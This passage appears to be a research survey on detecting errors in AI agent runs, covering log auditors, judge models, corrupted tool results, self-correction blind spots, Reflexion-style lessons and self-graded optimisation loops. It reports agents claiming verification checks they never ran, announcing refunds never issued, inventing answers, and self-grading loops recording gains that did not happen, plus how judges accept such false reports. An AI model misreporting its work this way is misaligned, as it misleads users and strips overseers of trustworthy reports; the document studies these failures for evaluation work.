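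Every run in TELBench contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often DRIFT raises false alarms on clean runs. An operator would need that figure before using DRIFT on live work, where about a third of runs might be clean. DRIFT also used 1.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens as the simple prompt.

The auditor may not have seen all the evidence either. With DeepSeek, the simple prompt averaged about 5,600 tokens per run, including the instructions. That is very little for a run with many searches, so the segments probably contained excerpts rather than whole web pages. A claim can look unsupported in such a record even if the agent read a page that supports it.

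### A right answer with invented support

Another TELBench run shows why the experts found errors in so many successful runs. The task was to find the title of an essay whose author gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent asked a second agent to search for candidates. The second agent named the historian Alexis Peri and reported that she had given the seven talks. But the log contains no tool calls by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent repeated the claim, said it had verified the other clues, and gave the correct title.

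This run would pass a test that compares only the final answer with a reference. The experts marked three segments as errors because the agent had claimed checks that do not appear in the log. Many of the simple prompts detected no error in this run, perhaps because the title it gave was right. But a reader who relies on the claimed checks could be misled, and the same method may produce a wrong title next time.

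### Judges that accept a false report

A judge that sees only the agent's answer cannot tell whether a tool ran. In Gurram's tests, three judge models compared each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". In 351 unaltered runs where the agent had run no tool, at least two of the three judges accepted 39% of the answers. Three human annotators saw the same information, and in eight of 85 runs at least two of them accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool.

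Such mistakes can greatly change a model's score. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 runs when a program looked for words from the task description in its answers. It scored 5.6% on the same runs when a validator checked the executed calls, their arguments, any changes to the records, and the values in the answer.

Giving the judge the log helps only if the judge uses it correctly. In *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, received the task, a list of points that a successful run had to cover, descriptions of the tools, and the run itself with its tool calls. It agreed with human annotators on 79% of the runs by two Claude models. In 45% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted the agent's false assumption that it had finished the task or had access to some information. The percentages work out to 18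 of 40 disagreements in 190 runs, so such errors misled the judge in roughly one run out of ten.

A fixed rule can prevent some of these mistakes. If the agent says it issued a refund, software can look for a successful refund call in the log before a judge reads anything. This check requires a rule for each kind of action, but its result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's message is.

### Wrong results in the right format

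All of these methods assume the log is correct, so they can't correct a false result from a tool. A detector might still notice that the result looks odd. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on 53 retail tasks from τ²-bench. For each task, they replayed the correct actions up to an order lookup, then replaced the result with an error message, changed the order's status to another valid status, or changed the payment identifier to a well-formed one that did not belong to the customer.

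For each result x, they measured how surprising the model found the text, first with only the tool's description (c₀) and then with the whole history as well (c₁):

S_k(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | c_k)

G(x) = S₁(x) − S₀(x)

Here |x| is the number of tokens. G is normally negative because the history makes a correct result easier to predict. If a false value conflicts with the history, G should rise.

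| Change to the result | S₀ rose | G rose |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

The error message always looked abnormal when judged by the tool's description alone, but S₀ rose in only about half of the cases with false values, as it would by chance.

The wrong payment identifier was detectable from the history only when the history already contained the right one. G rose in 30 of those 31 cases and in none of the other six. The false status was harder to detect because the history usually described the order in ordinary language or ruled out the status only through the shop's policy. A detector would have had to reason about the conflict rather than just compare probabilities.

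The false status was believable, and it still changed the model's most likely next action in 15 cases across the lookup and the steps after it. In nine of these, the new action would have altered the shop's records, which could have done damage. In none would the model have checked the order again. When the tool returned an error message instead, the most likely action changed in 28 cases, and in 16 of them the new action was to read the records again.

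These are probabilities from replayed runs of one small model, so they don't measure how many tasks would have failed. But they are consistent with the controlled test of e-commerce agents described at the start, where plausible wrong values did more harm than obvious failures.

### Faithful to the log, but false

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the tool results in the log. It is true if it agrees with the facts. These can come apart in either direction:

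| What happened | Does the answer match the log? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent announces a refund that it never issued | No | No |
| The research agent gives the right title but invents its checks | The title may, but the claimed checks do not | The title is correct |
| The lookup tool returns another order's delivery date, and the agent repeats it | Yes | No |
| The tool returns the temperature in Manchester, and the agent reports it as London's | The number does, but the city does not | No |
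| The agent reads 9 August as September 8 | Yes, if the checker makes the same mistake | No |

The Manchester case comes from Gurram's main experiment. Software changed one argument in the agent's first call after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The call was still valid, so the tool returned a correct result for the wrong question. In 376 pairs of runs where the altered run's calls executed without errors, 26% of answers were wrong without the change and 71% were wrong with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call with the right argument. A checker that searches the log for the reported temperature would find it and approve the answer. To catch the mistake, the checker also has to compare the arguments of the executed call with the user's request.

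The misread date in the refund run is a harder case. The log contains "09/08/2026", and a second model that also puts the month first would treat this as direct support for a delivery on September 8. DRIFT could follow that claim through every later step and still mark it as sound. To catch the error, the checker needs the shop's date format, which the tool result does not include.

If the lookup tool returns another order's date, reading the log correctly still gives the wrong answer. To catch this error, the shop would need a source that doesn't depend on the same database entry, such as the courier's delivery record.

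Reference answers can be wrong too. Gurram compared the stored solutions for 945 tasks with the requests the agents had received and found that 360 solutions (38%) contradicted the request, often because they contained a different product or date. An agent that did exactly what the user asked would have failed those tasks, so Gurram rebuilt the correct calls from the requests before scoring any runs.

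## Asking a model to find mistakes in its own work

The agent's own model is the easiest reviewer to use because it already has the task and the history. But in step 4 of the refund run, the model reviewed its own work and approved the mistake.

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, without extra training or outside help. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that on reasoning problems this kind of revision often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) review later work and note that successful self-correction usually relied on an outside signal, such as a tool or the result of running code. They also cite a finding that models can repair an error when told where it is, but can't find it themselves. Since then, developers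 have trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and often change course partway through. These models correct far more of the errors placed in their own output.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes a test designed to separate these two causes. A conversation with a language model consists of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Tsui put the same error in the user's turn in one version and in the model's turn in the other.

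In one of the simplest items, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong answer is 3. When both appear in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, and it usually points out that the answer is 2. When the 3 appears in the model's own turn, the model can carry on writing after it, but often it simply stops. The blind spot is

B = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

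where P(correct) is the share of items on which the model ends with the right answer. A model that gets 80 of 100 items right when the error is the user's and 20 right when the error is its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that were not reasoning models or had their reasoning mode switched off. The table shows their average accuracy on three sets of items. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

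| Items | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder mathematics problems with an error from a language model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Two commercial models did somewhat better, with a blind spot of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

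Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 18.1% right when the error was the user's and 2.0% when it was its own, a blind spot of 0.89. Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller blind spot on the school problems (0.79), although its accuracy fell further, from 89.5% to 19.0%.

The test also measures only whether a model corrects itself unprompted. A model can naturally stop after writing a complete answer, but it must reply to a message it receives. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of a turn's label from the effect of its position in the conversation.

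### Prompting, training and steering

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 went from 57% to 90% correct on all three sets together, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. Qwen3-32B got 4.5% right with its reasoning mode off, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79%, compared with 89% with reasoning on. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

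These gains don't show that "Wait" would improve an agent. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always changed its answer would do well. In 142 of the 286 trivial questions, the model chooses between two numbers or letters, such as which of 1 and 2 is smaller, so switching always gives the right answer. An operator would also need to know how often the word makes a model change a correct answer.

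Tsui suspected that the training data caused the blind spot and counted words that signal a correction, such as "wait", "no" and "hold on". In five public datasets for training ordinary chat models, the median example contained none. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Fewer than 2% of these traces were about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking rather than more arithmetic.

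Part of the reduction in the blind spot came from the trained model getting worse at correcting the user's errors. On the trivial questions, it corrected 61.9% of errors in its own turn, up from 13.6%, but its accuracy on the user's errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8%. If that accuracy had stayed at 79.7%, the blind spot would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.22 instead of the reported 0.09.

Steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. Tsui recorded the activations h at the last token of each error in both versions and averaged the difference:

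d = (1/N) Σ (h_model's turn − h_user's turn)

Subtracting a multiple of the direction d while the model processes its own error makes the activations more like those for a user's error. On the school problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B from 1.9% correct to 31.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 19.0% to 60.8% at the strongest setting. That closed about half the gap between accuracy on the model's own errors and accuracy on the user's errors. Changes of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

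"Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so it must work in some other way. The label on the turn therefore explains only part of the blind spot, at least in these two small models.

### Authorship or ignorance

One popular explanation is that a model overlooks an error because the model itself wrote it. Tsui's main test can't confirm this because the model didn't write the errors in either version of the test.

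Chen and colleagues tested the role label in a setting closer to self-critique. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the agent's reasoning and asked the agent to audit its work. In one version, the claim appeared only there. In the others, they also repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool result or a saved memory. The table gives the number of cases, out of 30, in which the model explicitly rejected the claim.

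| Model and task | Audit request only | Repeated as user's message | Repeated as tool result | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0 | 18 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 28 | 8 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 5 | 13 | 13 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 12 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 16 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, mathematics | 23 | 28 | 24 | 28 |

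In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best outside role raised the rate of explicit rejection by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B could recognise the bad arithmetic, since it rejected the claim in 26 of 30 cases when the claim came from memory.

However, an outside source was not enough on its own. The same model rejected the claim only once when it looked like a tool result, which matters for agents because much of what they read comes from tools. Repeating the claim also shows the model where to look, which the request to audit does not do. When Chen and colleagues put plain marks around the repeated claim, without a role label, Qwen2.5-72B rejected it more often, and adding the label increased rejections further. The relabelling did not improve final answers. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim.

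In another experiment, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and rate how correct their own fixes were. The ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly when the model saw the code in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in an earlier turn of the same conversation and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response.

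The bias was strongest when the model had just written the code itself, and much weaker when someone else's work was placed in the model's turn. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to produce the bias. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce it, so reasoning models may still rate their own work too generously, even if they correct more mistakes while writing.

These results show that a model can miss errors it is able to recognise, but not that most real errors are of this kind. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made on their own and showed them to the same models in a user's message, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed about 27 of its 274 errors.

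Tsui treats these percentages as a minimum for the share of errors a model knew enough to fix. The rest could reflect missing knowledge or some other failure to check. Presenting the work as someone else's left about 90% or more of the errors in place. The planted errors were much easier to correct, perhaps because the model would not have made them itself. An error's position in the conversation does cause models to miss errors, but missing knowledge seems to be a larger cause for natural mistakes by small models.

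### Mistakes in tool calls

An agent also has to recognise a bad tool call, and the tool's response often contains a clue. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 models from 2024 or earlier. Each model received the opening steps of a recorded task, and some of these excerpts ended with an error. The model had to decide whether the last call was wrong, name the kind of error and make the correct tool call.

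The researchers distinguished errors made by the agent from errors caused by the environment, such as a timeout or a missing permission. The agent should correct its own errors. It should retry a limited number of times after an environment error, then move on to another part of the task or tell the user it is stuck.

Apart from three models specially trained to use tools, which did very badly, the models judged 46% to 86% of the calls correctly. When a call was wrong, they chose the right tool next in 59% to 86% of cases. Results differed greatly between kinds of error, which the average doesn't show. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of errors the model noticed and the second is its score for the corrected call.

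| Error in the last call | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool from the list | 10% / 56% | 23% / 59% | 37% / 56% |
| Tool that does not exist | 93% / 66% | 98% / 70% | 94% / 59% |
| Wrong argument name | 93% / 91% | 80% / 93% | 95% / 91% |
| Wrong argument value | 94% / 91% | 86% / 90% | 97% / 94% |

A wrong tool with valid arguments is the hardest error to notice because the call works. If the refund agent needs the delivery date and calls a tool that returns the order date, it gets a real date in the right format. The other three errors often produce an error message. Many of the wrong values had a form that the tool rejected, so the high scores for wrong values don't show that a shop's agent would notice if it used the number of another real order.

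Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected only 10% of the wrong tools but often made the right call next. Like the models that worked out the right answer without rejecting the wrong claim, it could correct an error without reporting it. This does no harm when the wrong call only looked something up. But if the wrong call issued a refund, the correction doesn't reverse the payment, and a harness that relies on the model to report errors will miss the mistake.

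After environment errors, GPT-4o stopped repeating the failed call in 92% of cases but chose the right next tool or ended correctly in only 54%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 56% and 22%. Some models also invented an answer for the user instead of asking for guidance.

Most of the errors came from GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted to imitate a faulty assistant, so the other models were mostly tested on mistakes they hadn't made. When Huang and colleagues looked at errors in ordinary runs on four existing benchmarks, GPT-4o recovered from only 17% to 54% of them, depending on the benchmark.

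### Review in a fresh session

If the earlier conversation makes a model too lenient, the simplest remedy is to remove that conversation before the review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, such as making a working-day calculator count Saturdays. The model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

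| Review | What the reviewer saw | Share of findings that were planted errors | Share of planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 0.286 |
| One review, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 0.271 |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 0.238 |
| Second review, same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 0.217 |

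The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the planted errors. So the experiment supports using a new session for a second review, but not replacing the first review with one in a new session.

The paper's first version wrongly reported that the fresh session ranked highest in all three rounds, when it had done so only in the first. Song later corrected this and excluded one round of same-session reviews. In that round, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that round included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than all the alternatives.

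Another problem was that the fresh sessions answered in English, while the work and the same-session reviews were in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the score, because the program that matched findings to errors compared the findings' wording with a Korean answer key.

Every condition found less than 30% of the planted errors, although the strict matching probably missed some valid findings. A fresh session has the same knowledge as the old one but lacks its reasoning, so it can only help with errors the model missed because of that reasoning.

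### When the review condemns good work

A model checking its own work can also flag correct steps as errors. Huang and colleagues found that weaker models tended to do this, but their detection score counts both errors caught and correct steps left alone, so it doesn't give a separate rate of false alarms. In Song's experiment, the review in the fresh session produced an average of 4.5 findings per piece of work, of which 3.1 matched no planted error. A second review in the same session produced 5.5, of which 4.4 matched none. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real mistakes that the model made when it wrote the work, so the true share of false alarms may be lower.

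False alarms do the most damage to accurate models because those models have more right answers to change. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors without outside help, or one of the six it would make on 100 problems. If the same review also changed two of the 94 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy would fall to 93%. The few errors this model makes are probably hard to correct, which may be why it corrected a smaller share than two weaker models did.

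The same paper found that noticing and correcting errors are largely separate skills. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The correction rates fell to 15.5% and 12.8% when the models were given their own guesses about where the error was. Models correct errors well when given the true location, so their guesses probably pointed them to the wrong place.

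An operator should therefore test self-critique on correct work as well as on errors. Letting a critique trigger a check is also safer than letting it rewrite the answer directly. If a critique flags a date in the refund agent's work, the agent can quickly look the date up again. If the agent instead cancels a valid refund because the critique was wrong, the customer loses her money.

### When a second look adds information

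When a model rereads its own work, it gets no new facts, and it finds an error only if it can recognise the error on rereading. The review is more useful when it includes something the first attempt didn't have.

A test can give a model new information that helps it find mistakes in its own work. A coding agent that runs its program learns things it couldn't learn by rereading the code, and a failed test may also show where the error is. A reference source, such as a record of a shop's date format, can also provide new information.

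A fresh view is the weakest of the three. If the harness gave a new session only the raw order record and the 30-day rule, without the sentence "12 days have passed", the model would have to recalculate the number of days. That could catch an arithmetic error, but probably not the misread date.

Song's own paper, written with Claude's help, shows that a review in a new session can still miss errors. A new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that did not match the results, but it did not question the reference list. A later session, asked to verify the references, found that 7 of the 15 entries had wrong or invented author names, which comparing parts of the draft with each other could not have revealed.

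## When reflection carries an error into later attempts

An agent that misses a mistake while reviewing its own work spoils one attempt. Some agents also write a note about what they think went wrong and read it before they try again, which researchers call reflection. If the note is wrong, every later attempt starts from that error.

### How Reflexion works

Shinn and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Reflexion, in 2023. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and repeats four steps.

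1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. This can be a fixed rule, another call to the model, or unit tests, which are small programs that compare a function's output with the right answer. It only has to report success or failure.
3. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson that explains the failure and proposes a new approach.
4. The harness adds the lesson to the agent's memory, and the agent tries again with that memory in its prompt.

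If M_t is the memory before attempt t and r_t is the lesson from that attempt, then

M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {r_t}

This rule only adds lessons. It neither tests them nor removes them.

In the 2023 experiment on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% alone and 91.0% with Reflexion. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with one retry per problem and reported 81.7% without Reflexion and 89.4% with it. GPT-4 alone had only one attempt at each problem, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 improved from 34% to 51% in the original and from 32% to 44% in the repeat.

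### Lessons about the wrong object

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) tested whether such lessons were correct. It used old public logs in which a GPT-3.5 Turbo agent had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent wrote at least one lesson for 50 of those tasks.

The researchers first measured repetition. They counted a lesson as repeated if its wording was at least 85% similar to that of an earlier lesson on the same task:

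repetition rate = repeated lessons / (all lessons − 1)

The rate was at least 0.5 on 16 of the 50 tasks, a condition the paper calls frozen memory. The agent needed an average of 7.6 trials on these tasks, compared with 1.5 on the others. Part of this gap comes from how the rate is defined, because an agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one lesson and so can't have repeated one.

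They then checked whether each lesson named the object the task was about. This is a lenient test, since a lesson can name the right object and still attribute the failure to the wrong step. None of the 121 lessons from the 16 frozen tasks passed. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment had shown the agent the correct task at the start of every attempt.

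A score of zero out of 121 is suspiciously extreme. The paper also reports that each of these tasks took between 2 and 14 trials to solve, which implies that the agent eventually solved all of them, including the one with the mug. It is unlikely to have solved that task while looking for a tomato. The agent may have ignored its lessons in the end, or the study may have matched some logs with the wrong tasks, which could have happened because the researchers took each object's name from a folder name.

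Dixit and colleagues found better evidence of harm when they reran the 16 tasks, erasing the agent's memory before every attempt and allowing ten attempts per task. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, though they had taken it seven and eight attempts when it kept its lessons. It failed the other 14, so the evidence that false lessons prevented success comes from two tasks.

### Why a bare failure signal invites a false cause

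A pass or fail signal at the end of a long run doesn't identify the step that went wrong. The prompt still requires an explanation, so the model writes a plausible one.

Suppose a supervisor marks the refund run as failed without giving a reason. The agent might conclude that it should have deducted a delivery charge and save that as a lesson. It would then underpay the next customer with a valid claim. If the supervisor had added that the kettle arrived 42 days earlier, the agent would have had a fact that contradicted its reading of the date.

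The signal itself can also be wrong. In a HotpotQA run from Ozer and colleagues, the agent had to name a brewery in Escondido, California, and answered "Stone Brewing Co". The reference answer was "Stone Brewing", so the exact-match evaluator rejected the agent's answer because of the extra word. On its fifth attempt, after several rounds of reflection, the agent was still searching for a different brewery and ran out of actions without answering.

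Dixit and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback. The share of tasks with frozen memory was 32% on ALFWorld and 82% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. It was 17% on HumanEval, where a failed test shows the input and the expected output. This fits their explanation, but writing a function differs from shopping in many other ways. The HumanEval figure comes from only 4 of 23 problems, so its difference from ALFWorld could be due to chance.

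To fix this, they used a program to find the failures by searching each log for actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and for identical actions in a row. The prompt for the next lesson then contained the task, the failed actions, the responses and an instruction not to invent another interpretation.

With this prompt, 134 of 156 lessons (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The improvement in naming was almost guaranteed, because the new prompt repeated the task and asked for exact object names. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, only one more than with no memory.

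The paper also claims an improvement over the original agent, which it reports as solving none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. But its own list of trials implies that the original agent solved 12 of them within that limit. The only usable comparison is therefore with the agent that had no memory.

Naming the right object was also not enough. Without the remedy, GPT-4o mini named it in all 142 of its lessons but solved only two tasks, and its average repetition rate was still 0.53. On one task, it wrote its lessons as numbered plans and then entered the text of those plans as commands, which the environment did not recognize.

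### A lesson that changed the task

In one HumanEval problem, the task is to write a function that adds up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. For a list containing 5 and 3, the answer is 25 + 9 = 34. The function is misleadingly named "double_the_difference".

Ozer and colleagues recorded an agent that failed this problem on its first attempt. In its lesson, the agent did not identify the bug and gave the function a new purpose, to "double the difference of the elements in the list", which it had probably guessed from the function's name. It then rewrote the whole function to match. For the list above, doubling the difference gives 2 × (5 − 3) = 4.

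The second attempt was therefore further from the goal than the first, even though the agent had followed its lesson. Another failed test would show only that 4 was wrong, and the agent could respond by improving its code for the wrong task. Since the original description remained available throughout, a harness could compare each new lesson with it before saving the lesson, and reject any that changes what the function should do.

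Ozer and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They also found agents that kept the task but repeated the same loop or counting error after reflecting on it. To address these failures, they had several copies of the model, given roles such as "QA engineer" or "code reviewer", discuss each failure and agree on one lesson. With GPT-3.5, this raised the HumanEval score from 76.4% with Reflexion to 82.6% and took about three times as many model calls. The new method allowed three attempts at each problem, while their Reflexion setup allowed two, which may explain part of the gain.

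### Loops that grade their own progress

Some agents work for weeks on tasks that have no final answer to check, such as increasing the number of customers who sign up for a service. They propose a change, decide whether it helped and move on. Park and Choi's July 2026 pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured what happens when the agent judges its own changes.

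The agent edited a website to increase signups. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated signups from four features of the site: a clear button, page size, the number of signup steps and text length. The researchers tested three versions that differed in who decided whether to keep a change. After each rejection, they returned the site to its last accepted state. They ran each version three times for six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

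| Who accepted or rejected changes | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| A program that measured signups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes had no effect or reduced signups. In one self-graded run, it raised signups from 33 to 104 with three good changes. Signups then fell to 91 after it added customer testimonials and an email box, but the agent recorded six improvements in a row.

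The stronger model was more critical, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 38% of those that did. It could read every file but could not tell from them how the simulated customers would respond. The same model accepted no unhelpful changes on a second task, where the goal was to meet five visible requirements, such as including an email field. The agent's own grades remained unreliable even on that task, and half of the changes the agent accepted brought no improvement.

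The measuring program accepted only changes that increased signups, so two of its figures follow from that rule. It could not accept a harmful change, and the site could not end below its peak. The fair comparison is between the final signup counts, but three repetitions with one agent model are too few to establish how much they differ. Real signups would also be slower and noisier than simulated ones.

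In a further test, the program told the agent only whether it had accepted a change, not the signup numbers. Final signups averaged 110.0, almost the same as before. A yes or no was enough here because it followed a single change and the harness undid every failed change. In ALFWorld, the same kind of signal covers a whole run, so the agent has to guess which action caused a failure.

An outside measurement can also reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted more signups and the program accepted the change. The stronger model's objection to such a change had been that it would increase unverified signups, which a real business might well care about.

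### What rounds and approvals reveal

The record of a loop usually shows how many times a critic reviewed the work and whether it approved. These counts can be high even when the critic checked little, so they are not reliable evidence of quality.

*Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a loop in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers a question, criticises the answer and revises it, up to a set limit. The loop stops early if the critique is the single word "CONFIRMED". The paper's tables for 100 reasoning questions show that the critic usually approved the first answer, although one sentence in the paper concludes that it rarely did. Every question went through at least two rounds, but the count evidently includes the review itself, so a question with two rounds usually had one answer and one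 approval. Accuracy was 74% without the loop and 73% to 74% with it.

For a larger set of 500 questions, Yu and colleagues compared the critic's first decision with the correctness of the answer:

| Critic's decision | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 68% | 16% |
| Asked for a revision | 6% | 10% |

The critic's approval added little information, since 81% of the first answers it approved were right, compared with 74% of all first answers. Its requests for revision were more informative, because 10 of every 16 answers it wanted revised were wrong. However, it requested revision for only 10 of every 26 wrong answers.

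On competition mathematics, the critic approved 82% of the final answers, but the scoring program marked only 40% as correct, so at least half of the approved answers were scored as wrong. The loop still raised accuracy from 26% to 40%. Both figures are surprisingly low for this model, so the scoring program may have rejected some correct answers.

The model's stated confidence was even less useful. When prompted for a number, the model gave at least 90% for its first answer to each of the 100 questions. Any stopping rule with a threshold at or below 90% would have ended the loop before the first review.

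The number of rounds may also reflect the software's rules. *GANDR* (2026), a system that writes legal memos, accepted the first draft in 912 of 925 runs. A separate critic reviewed each draft, but the software used an automatic check to decide whether to accept it and did not act on the critic's verdict. First-round acceptances therefore don't show that the critic approved the drafts.

An agent can make many edits with little checking. *Procedura* (2026), a system for building 3D models, uses a separate reviewer to look for defects. Without a rule to enforce reviews, the agent made 15 edits after only two reviews, and most of those edits responded to a description of a model that had since changed. With the rule, there was about one review per edit.

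Rejections show at least that the critic affected the work. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), which converts published mathematics into a form that a computer can check, the reviewer sent back 11 of 14 translated sections at least once and had accepted all of them by the fourth round. But a final approval could mean either that the section was now right or that the reviewer no longer noticed its errors. Distinguishing the two would require a separate test of the accepted sections.

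The last revision may go unreviewed. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers written by research agents. A reviewer reran the code for each first draft, reproduced the reported numbers and still asked for revisions to all five. Most of the main objections were about the interpretation of the results. In one draft, control tests with meaningless data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the abstract presented the result without that qualification. The agents fully or partly adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings, but nobody reviewed the final versions to see whether the changes had fixed the problems.

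### Forcing lessons into a fixed format

A vague lesson is hard to act on, so a developer might require the model to choose an error type from a list and write a specific correction. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, April 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions that the model had not answered correctly on its first attempt. The list contained four reasoning errors, such as using the wrong passage, and one formatting error. Software prevented the model from generating any token that would break the format, so every lesson was correctly formatted.

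Accuracy fell from 50% with free-text lessons to 38% with the fixed format. The model failed 23 questions that it had solved with free text and solved 11 that it had failed. This suggests that the fixed format hurt accuracy, but the evidence is not conclusive (p = 0.059).

The problem is clearer in the lessons themselves, where the model labelled 96 of the 100 first failures as formatting errors and the other four as retrieval errors. On 58 questions, it repeated the formatting diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Each of these lessons had a valid category and a specific instruction, but the format could not ensure that the category was right.

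Some of the formatting diagnoses were correct, because the evaluator could be strict about wording. One question was how many centuries a dwelling took to build, and the evaluator rejected "Three" because the expected answer was "three centuries". The free-text lesson mentioned a difference in phrasing, but the agent repeated its answer. With the fixed format, the lesson was an exact instruction to write "Three centuries", and the next attempt succeeded.

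In another run, the agent had to determine whether the band Lawson or American Music Club had more members. It correctly answered "Lawson" on its second attempt, but the system recorded a failure, apparently because it did not extract the answer. The model then wrote a lesson that blamed a retrieval error and said American Music Club probably had more members. On the next attempt, the agent reread the source, rejected the lesson and answered "Lawson" again, this time successfully. Zhou presents this as a case in which the model found the underlying error once the formatting was right. Judging from the log, however, the model seems to have invented a retrieval error to explain a fault in the evaluation.

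### Learning from reliable tool errors

Reflection is better grounded when the environment reports what failed. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on examples that paired a wrong tool call with a diagnosis and a corrected call.

To build these examples, the researchers started with correct runs and broke one call in each. They changed the order of calls, repeated a call, substituted another tool or damaged the arguments. A language model then simulated the tool's error message. Another step compared the broken call with the original to produce a diagnosis, which people edited. The corrected call came directly from the original run, so the correction was always known to be right. Two annotators took 18 days to edit about 5,000 examples.

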